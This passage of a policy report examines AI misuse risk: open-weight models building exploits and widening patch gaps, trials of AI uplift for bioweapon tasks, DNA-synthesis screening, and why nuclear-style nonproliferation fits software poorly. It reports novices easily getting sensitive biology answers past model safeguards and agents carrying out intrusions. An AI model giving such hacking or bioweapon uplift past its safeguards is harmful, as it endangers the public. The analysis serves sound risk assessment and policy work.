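None of the strongest results above came from a gaming PC. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips. One version of GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights. Even at 4 bits each, they take up 160 GB, five times the memory of an RTX 5090. An expensive Mac with 512 GB of shared memory could hold the model but would run it slowly.

A single home machine would probably be too slow to develop a Firefox exploit before the next update, since Firefox now ships one every week. One Firefox exploit cost $1,000, which would buy roughly two billion tokens at the price AISI gives for GLM-5.2. A Mac that produces 118 tokens a second, the published speed of a much smaller model, would need about seven months to generate that many. Most tokens in this kind of work are text that the model rereads, which is much faster than generating new text. If only one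 in twenty were new, generating them would take about eleven days. An attacker with several machines could divide the work.

Models that fit on a gaming graphics card are also much worse at hacking. The small model in *Tiny Enough to Break In*, for example, could not recover from its mistakes. GLM-5.3 recovered well from its own in the Firefox experiment, where it diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and combined several partial attacks into one that worked.

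These limits will loosen. If the model size needed for hacking fell tenfold a year, as Puri estimated for general tests, a model five times smaller than the 320-billion-weight version of GLM-5.3 could match it at hacking in about eight months, around spring 2027. Progress in hacking may well be slower, because hacking depends on long unsupervised work, which the general tests do not measure. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has published an argument that governments should already prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk.

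For most criminals, waiting for that would make little sense, since the patch-gap experiment needed nothing more than paid access to a hosted model.

### The argument over an open Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills approach those of the best available. Both OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies that publish such models.

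Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a somewhat weaker model that nobody monitors is more dangerous than a stronger one behind a company's controls. Most criminal hacking does not depend on any one difficult task, so a model that is only better at building exploits might change little. But a capable model that runs privately can help at every stage. One person, checking in now and then, could direct a team of AI agents that break into a network, stay there and spread.

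Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, took the opposite view in the autumn, arguing that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought break-ins would have increased, but that this would have sped up an existing problem rather than created a new kind of catastrophe. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he judged to have reached the same level of ability. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public sign that much had changed.

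This is a useful check on the more dramatic predictions, but it is not a fair test of an open release of Mythos in April. Before the GLM-5.3 weights came out, selected defenders had used Mythos Preview for months and, according to Fasano and colleagues, found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Attackers with an open Mythos in April would have faced software without any of the resulting repairs. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and outsiders would see little of what they did with it.

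Lambert later also stressed that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Someone who can break into Firefox still has to get people to visit a page that contains the exploit. In its work on published fixes, Anthropic accepts that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection all take time and resources. It adds that a shortage of expertise used to limit exploit-building more than any other step, and that AI has made this step much easier. Criminals already know how to do the remaining steps.

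The warnings also have a weakness, because they use words like "severe" and "disaster" without a threshold for how much harm qualifies. One reader could call an expensive year for every company that runs a website a disaster, and another could call it "more or less fine", so part of the dispute is about word choice.

### Black October

In late October 2026, so many serious flaws and break-ins came to light within a few days that some security experts called the month "Black October". In *AISN #84*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) attribute this to AI both finding flaws and helping hackers exploit them.

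The largest case was a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The flaw, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker take control of the computer behind any site running an unrepaired version. According to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), several teams had found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. They planned to distribute the repair before announcing the flaw, but word of it leaked more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who decided to ship repaired versions ahead of schedule, said his team had found the same flaw independently that night after hearing only that something was coming in PHP.

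GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code, then disclosed critical flaws, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals after a suspected theft. Advisories from CERT.UG, Uganda's computer emergency team, list a second PHP flaw that the first patch did not fix and a ten-year-old flaw in the web server NGINX. Exploit code for the NGINX flaw is public.

The public evidence does not establish that open-weight models caused these incidents. The best-documented case seems to involve a closed model, which researchers were using to get the flaw repaired. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that experts blame AI for the attacks and describes hackers who now mostly supervise AI agents. That supports a link with AI in general, but not with any particular open-weight model. Lambert notes that the Binance incident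 is weak evidence of any change, because thieves have robbed cryptocurrency companies for years.

Much of Black October also consisted of disclosures rather than attacks. A sharp rise in reported flaws would be expected if defenders were using AI to search old code. Such searches may make software safer in the end, but every published repair also opens a patch gap. Closed models could therefore have found most of the flaws while open-weight models helped criminals exploit them before users updated. The Firefox experiment shows that this was technically possible in October. It is hard to tell from outside whether it happened, because an exploit rarely contains evidence of which model helped write it.

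By the end of the month, Lambert had partly changed his mind. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for the expensive, forced change he expected in how companies build and repair software, and he gave more credit to those who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He thought the chaos had so far affected the companies that run large digital services but not public infrastructure.

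He also sees open-weight models as a counterweight, because defenders can use them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated.

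## How much closer does AI bring a small group to a biological weapon?

Unlike most hacking, building a biological weapon requires physical work. A group needs information, materials, equipment, hands-on skill and a way to deliver the weapon, and failing at any of these stops it.

AI lowers these barriers unequally. It is already good at explaining published science, but it can't supply restricted materials or a laboratory. It can coach people through practical work, but the results so far are mixed. There is little public evidence on delivery, partly because researchers can't test it safely. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares the problem to a ladder on which each attacker already has some rungs. The same model therefore helps a novice, a trained biologist and a well-equipped laboratory by very different amounts.

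### Why a rich cult failed

Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, a lot of money, its own laboratories and a biological programme run by a man with graduate training in the field. In the early 1990s the cult tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but these attempts caused no known deaths. Its chemical programme got further, and in March 1995 members released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

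One explanation is that the biological attacks failed because the attackers knew too little. A good chatbot might have caught mistakes like using the harmless strain mentioned earlier. If such mistakes were the main cause, AI removes much of what protected Tokyo.

Another explanation is that the cult lacked hands-on skill. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the weapons scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even state programmes struggled because much of the work depends on skills that people learn from one another. If so, even accurate written advice would help less.

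The cult's organisation may also have been at fault. A study led by Richard Danzig for the Center for a New American Security found that the cult's strict hierarchy made weapons projects easy to start and pay for, but distorted members' judgement of how well the projects were going. Organisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the cult produced nerve gas under the same hierarchy. AI can't make a leader listen to bad news, but a model on a private computer would let a secretive group get expert advice without telling an outsider.

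These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from one group which mattered most. Aum also worked before laboratories could easily order long pieces of custom DNA, so a group today would face different obstacles.

### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) measures the ability to solve practical problems in virology laboratories. An answer counts only if it picks out every correct statement from a list. Expert virologists, who could use the internet, averaged about 22 per cent on questions from their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that o3 beat 94 per cent of the experts.

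Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested whether novices could get at this knowledge. They gave 57 people hard biology problems from eight sets of tasks, all done in writing or on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several leading models, and the others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, which is the fourfold gain mentioned at the start of the report. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores for comparison. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

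The models often did better alone than when novices used them. The novices ignored good answers or asked the wrong questions, which suggests they could get better results from the same models with practice.

Earlier trials of this kind had found much less benefit from AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2024, one with 15 small teams and one with 30 experts, and neither found a significant benefit. In 2025 a trial of Claude Opus 4 found that participants with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. CSIS describes another study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan. If one person in ten could write such a plan unaided, about one in three could with AI.

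### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of practical work, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

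Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI helped most with keeping cells alive, where 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it. Even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

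AI may still have made a difference in the trial, because so few people finished that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. A very large benefit from mid-2025 models therefore looks unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

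The result surprised specialists, who had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group to finish. The study also left out several barriers that a real group would face, since Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to join the steps into one project.

### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

A novice in a laboratory must notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the right one by hand, whereas a written test ends with the answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests also make the models look better than they are because experts write the questions. A beginner may not know which details to mention. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because people learn more from watching a technique than from reading about it.

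Some participants failed because they chose the wrong materials or method, not because they lacked manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task required participants to choose materials from a catalogue, a problem that a computer can solve. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but they found that 27 people had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method. By their count, 29 people could have succeeded, and 12 did.

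The success rate at the practical step might therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count. The higher figure probably overstates novices' ability, since those who chose correctly may also have been the most careful workers. But bad advice did account for part of what had looked like a lack of skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

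The remaining disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by doing a job and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) divide it by how long it takes to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a teacher or weeks without one, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills.

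The Massachusetts trial supports half of this. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, which experts had expected to be hard. Yet only about 6 per cent of all participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks, with everything they needed at hand. A long chain of tasks may be hard to complete even if each skill is easy to learn, though a patient group would have more than eight weeks.

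### Last year's models

Trials like this become outdated quickly. METR (2026) reports that four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and its results appeared six months after the last session. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests are still informative.

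That schedule works for closed models, because a company can tighten their safeguards afterwards, but not for models that people have already downloaded. In CAISI's tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025 that is newer than every model the novices used. The best laboratory evidence therefore comes from models weaker than those now free to download.

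Newer evidence comes mostly from tasks done on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with programming, found that leading agents match or beat human experts. In one real-world test, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot that joined pieces of DNA. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already concluded that models could guide motivated users towards a weapon. Their conclusion rests on the guidance that models give, but the Massachusetts trial shows that what a novice achieves can fall far short of that guidance.

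*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that people with some training may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. The large laboratory trial didn't test this. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic could see and block those conversations only because they took place on its own service.

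### What the barriers do together

A group has to get past every barrier, so its chance of success is roughly the product of its chances at each one:

$$s = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4.$$

The table uses invented numbers. In it, AI multiplies the chance of a sound plan by four and the chance of success in the laboratory by 1.4. Both figures are close to the results of the two trials above. The last column adds controls that make materials ten times harder to get.

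| Barrier | Without AI | With AI | With AI and strict controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Materials and equipment | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Laboratory work | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| Delivery | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Success per 10,000 attempts** | **1** | **5.6** | **0.56** |

In this example, AI makes success more than five times as likely, but success remains rare. Better control of materials more than cancels the effect. The barriers aren't independent in practice, since a group with better knowledge may also choose an easier route or waste less material. AI could also persuade more people to try.

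Forecasters expect the risk of a human-caused outbreak to rise less than the benefit from AI measured in laboratory trials. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that this risk would roughly double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models answer biology questions that leading closed models refuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the non-profit SaferAI's biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that SaferAI placed the model only a few months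 behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

A small test suggests open models' answers can be good. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), an expert in molecular biology graded several models' answers to one question about a method for preparing clinical samples. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85 per cent on their highest settings, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 75 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question graded by one expert isn't enough to rank the models, but the refusal shows how filters can push legitimate researchers towards models without them.

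A home computer's slowness matters less here than in hacking. Participants in the Massachusetts trial sent an average of 23 messages a day. Generating 23 replies of a thousand tokens each at five tokens a second would take about an hour and a quarter, or longer if the model reasons before it answers. An expensive home machine that can hold a large model is therefore fast enough for advice. Web search can make up for some of the facts that smaller models fail to recall.

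Before releasing its open model Beam, the company Reflection ran a small trial to see whether Beam gave novices more help with planning than Kimi K3 did. Reflection acknowledges in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. Comparing a new model with one already available is a reasonable way to measure the danger a release adds, but it can miss the gradual build-up of danger across releases that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

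### Specialist biological models

A chatbot mainly explains what people already know, while the biological sequence models described earlier can propose proteins or whole genomes that don't exist in nature. *BioTIER* (2026) notes growing concern about pathogens designed this way. Developers may leave hazardous data out of training, but people who have the weights can try to train the model on it themselves.

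In August 2026 researchers reported using such models to generate thousands of genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked, according to CSIS. The team needed expert biologists, specially adapted models, computer filtering, made-to-order DNA and extensive laboratory screening. For now, these tools mainly extend what skilled people can do.

A chatbot that can operate the specialist software would let less skilled people use that software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that the two together can do more than the chatbot alone, and may give help that the chatbot alone would refuse. Someone would still have to turn the resulting design into DNA.

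### Screening DNA orders

Some companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Many routes to a dangerous pathogen would pass through these suppliers, so biosecurity specialists treat ordering DNA as the leading chokepoint, a step that an attacker can't easily avoid and that few suppliers control. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. Staff investigate any match and can refuse or report the order.

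Nucleic acid screening began voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the years after scientists showed in 2002 that they could build a virus chemically. In 2024 the US government made screening a condition of federal research funding in the life sciences, but relied largely on suppliers' own declarations.

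On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a stricter one, which takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life-science funding must buy DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

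The policy does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that serves only such customers can skip screening and undercut its competitors on price. Two bills in Congress would cover the whole market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law.

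Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen but doesn't require it. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, as the American advocacy group ARI (2026) noted in January, but the European Parliament and the member states must still approve the law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread anyway, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

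Screening also has technical gaps. In 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), which summarises reporting by the journal *Science*, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points out that the American policy exempts the shortest sequences and that customers can spread their orders among suppliers. The software also has difficulty with designs that resemble no known pathogen, since it works largely by comparing orders with known sequences. NIST has to run the system without guaranteed funding.

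### Will the chokepoint last?

Physical barriers erode too. Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make its own DNA, with no order for a supplier to inspect, and more laboratories will do so as the machines get cheaper and better. The new American policy requires these machines to block any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes in the same article that this applies only to new machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange old ones, but they don't have to. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter organisms in many ways without making DNA from scratch.

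Automation may also lower the skill barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments from plain-language requests and machines carry them out. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed, and Turner stresses that nobody has shown a novice could use it for dangerous work. A company selling such a service would at least know its customers and could check their requests.

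Defenders of screening reply that it can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screen and each of those catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, a buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 72 per cent chance of being caught on the first order. The chance falls to zero if the buyer knows which suppliers don't screen and orders from one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers unsure about which suppliers would let an order through.

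This erosion is also slower and easier to reverse than the spread of software. Manufacturers have to build and sell each synthesiser, and its users need a continuing supply of chemicals. A government can require safeguards in the next generation of machines and gradually retire the old ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that oversight is already falling behind as technical barriers drop. So this advantage depends on governments acting while most DNA still comes from companies they can regulate.

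## Why do the tools of nonproliferation transfer badly to software?

Screening DNA orders works, to the extent it does, because an attacker needs a physical product that few companies make. Governments have long applied the same idea to nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation policy tries to stop a dangerous technology from spreading, and its nuclear version is a popular template for AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 studies that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. The comparison holds up fairly well for the data centres that train leading models, but it fails once a model's weights are public.

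### What keeps nuclear weapons scarce

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), and no terrorist has ever used one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) says the controls on nuclear technology probably deserve some of the credit.

The hardest part of a nuclear bomb to get is the explosive material. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes two ways to make it. A country can mine and process uranium, then enrich it, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Or it can irradiate uranium in a reactor and extract plutonium from the spent fuel. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for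 a bomb. Even a plant that wasted nothing would need about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium to produce that much.

Reactors and enrichment plants are hard to hide, and nuclear material is radioactive, so inspectors can measure it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that inspectors keep an account of all the nuclear material in a country and check it on routine visits, using seals and cameras between visits. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 such checks at over 1,300 sites.

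Few countries make the specialised equipment, and they coordinate their export rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the system an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get without them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons also agreed not to acquire them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament.

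That bargain took more than twenty years to reach. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one explanation that Hatz reviews, the Soviets saw the plan as a way to lock in America's lead, and the later treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

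States that break the rules can face sanctions or military attack. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Iran still had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or visit another enrichment plant it had declared at Isfahan. The IAEA did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. A determined state can therefore obstruct inspectors for a long time. But other governments at least know whom to press, and four of them pressed Iran at an IAEA meeting that November, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

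Most of these arrangements restrain states. Each country is responsible for protecting its own nuclear material from thieves, and the IAEA has no legal authority over how countries do this. Terrorists probably lack nuclear weapons because they can't make the material themselves and because governments guard what exists.

### How AI compares

The table compares nuclear control with two stages in the life of an AI model.

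| What helps nuclear control | Training a frontier model | A published file of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | None, since every copy is as good as the original |
| Large, visible plants | Data centres that use as much power as a city | An ordinary computer or a memory stick |
| Quantities to measure | Chips and electricity | None |
| Few suppliers | A handful of chip companies | Anyone who has the file |
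| States to bargain with or punish | Known companies and their governments | Users who may be anonymous |

Training a frontier model resembles a nuclear programme in several ways. Kembery points out that few organisations can afford it, that the amount of compute gives regulators an early sign of what a model might do, and that the equipment is physical. But even training is harder to monitor than a nuclear programme. Chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they can uranium. An inspector who counted every chip in a data centre still wouldn't know what the finished model could do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an "IAEA for AI" would copy the institution without the measurements that make it work.

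Unlike enriched uranium, a model's weights can be copied and sent over the internet. The 32-billion-weight model described earlier takes up 16 GB at 4 bits per weight. Someone with a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download it in about 21 minutes, and the supplier still has a copy.

Copying also makes partial success much less useful. If police recover 99 per cent of a stolen stock of uranium, the thief may not have enough left for a bomb. But suppose that a thousand people have a set of weights and that the authorities have a 99 per cent chance of finding and deleting each copy. The chance that they get every copy is

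$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about one in 23,000. One surviving copy is enough to supply everybody again.

Nuclear secrets are easy to copy too. In the 2000s, investigators of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network found digital designs for a nuclear weapon on computers in Switzerland. The Swiss government destroyed the files, but nobody could be sure that these were the only copies. But the designs were of little use without the explosive material. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, because weights let people skip training, the most expensive step. Publishing weights is closer to handing out enriched uranium than blueprints.

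Few people have a legitimate reason to own enriched uranium, so possession is itself suspicious. But companies, students and hobbyists use the same open-weight models that a criminal might want, so police who found GLM-5.3 on someone's computer would learn very little about what the owner planned to do with it. Governments also built and controlled nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead AI research and sell the results, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists.

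Another difference is that the cost of training AI keeps falling. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner imagines a bomb that needs less uranium each year. At first, governments could monitor mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains uranium. (At about three grams per tonne, the top metre of a hectare holds roughly 45 kilograms.) The controls would become more intrusive even as they became less effective.

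Similarly, if governments try to keep one fixed ability out of everyone's hands, they have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips as training methods improve. Suppose that training a model with this ability takes 10,000 chips, and that better methods cut that number to a third each year. After four years it takes about 120 chips, and after eight years one or two. Experiments suggest that better methods help small training runs less, so the last part of this decline could take much longer. Toner contrasts this with policies aimed at the most advanced systems at any given time, under which governments can keep monitoring the largest data centres.

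### Two leaks that nobody could reverse

The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many people hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. In June a second program, NotPetya, used it in an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. American officials put NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion.

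The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya, so the worst attacks came from states, although ordinary criminals also used EternalBlue. Even so, the leak shows that a well-funded intelligence agency can lose control of its own software, and that anyone can then use it.

Nobody could withdraw EternalBlue once it had leaked, but a patch protected each computer whose owner installed it. This worked because EternalBlue attacked one known flaw. No single patch would protect against a leaked model that can find new flaws, so defenders would have to keep fixing the flaws it found.

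Meta announced its first LLaMA models in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets users copy a file from one another without a central server. Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but other copies kept circulating. Training the largest version had taken 2,048 data-centre chips about three weeks. By the middle of March, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and researchers at Stanford University had fine-tuned it to follow instructions for less than $600.

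No known disaster followed, but the models were weak by today's standards, and Meta itself published the weights of their successor, Llama 2, five months after announcing the originals. The case is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a dangerous model leaked, though it does show how quickly a restriction on access can fail.

### How the United States lost control of encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments long treated it as military technology, partly because it took specialised machines. In 1943 the US Navy paid about $50,000 for each of its code-breaking "Bombes", roughly $1 million in today's money. After the war the NSA dominated the field. American law put encryption on the Munitions List alongside tanks and missiles, so anyone exporting it needed a licence.

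In the 1970s, university researchers published methods that let two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The best known, RSA, dates from 1977. For more than a decade these methods made little difference to ordinary people because few had a computer fast enough to run RSA comfortably. The government could still control most encryption by controlling a few manufacturers, which sold expensive products and could not risk breaking the law.

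In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave personal computer owners strong encryption. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon reached foreign countries. Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported munitions, and closed the case in 1996 without charges.

The export rules had become hard to defend. The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook containing source code but not a disk containing the same code. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which readers abroad could scan and turn back into a program. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that protesters wore RSA code on T-shirts.

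Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas, so the constitution protects it as speech. The court withdrew that ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its encryption rules before they did. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court also held that source code is protected speech, but said the government could still regulate it if it had a strong enough reason.

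Businesses also wanted change, because the controls forced American companies to sell weakened versions of their products abroad, many with keys only 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by using borrowed computers to try them. Foreign competitors could sell stronger encryption. President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to ordinary trade rules in 1996, and in January 2000 the government allowed exports of most encryption products after a review.

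The law hardly changed between the publication of RSA and the release of PGP, but home computers became fast enough to use RSA. A licence requirement that worked on a few manufacturers did little to stop millions of people from copying a free program. The weak encryption made for export also did lasting damage. In 2015, fifteen years after the government had relaxed the rules, researchers found that attackers could make modern browsers and websites use it.

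### Why AI might turn out differently

The loss of control over encryption made most people safer. Banks, shops and hospitals now depend on it, although criminals use it to hide from the police. The mathematics favours the defender. Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of someone trying every possible key, while the user barely notices the difference. Moving from a 56-bit key to a 128-bit key multiplies the attacker's work by

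$$2^{128-56} = 2^{72} \approx 5\times10^{21}.$$

Cheaper computers helped people who wanted to keep secrets more than people who wanted to break them. If they had helped codebreakers more, PGP's spread would have exposed bank accounts and private letters, and the government's attempt to stop it would look wiser today.

No similar rule guarantees that AI favours defenders. AI can find software flaws for attackers as well as defenders, and it may help somebody make a pathogen faster than it helps others make a vaccine. The history of encryption is strong evidence that governments struggle to control software people can run at home, but it is a poor guide to whether people will be harmed when that control fails.

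Governments also have an advantage with AI that they lacked with encryption. A single competent student can write an encryption program from a published description and put it online for everyone, but training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If every company able to build a dangerous model keeps its weights secret, people at home have no such model to download.

Courts have protected source code as speech because people can read it and learn from it. Nobody can read billions of model weights that way, so it is less clear that publishing them counts as speech.

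### Controls on spyware and printed guns

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty states to coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the controlled items, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls this addition the closest precedent for international export controls on a category of software.

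The new entry mostly covered systems for building and operating spyware. When the United States proposed a rule to implement it in 2015, security researchers protested that they would need licences to tell foreign colleagues about software flaws or to use common testing tools. The government abandoned that draft and renegotiated the entry. In 2017 the members exempted work on reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

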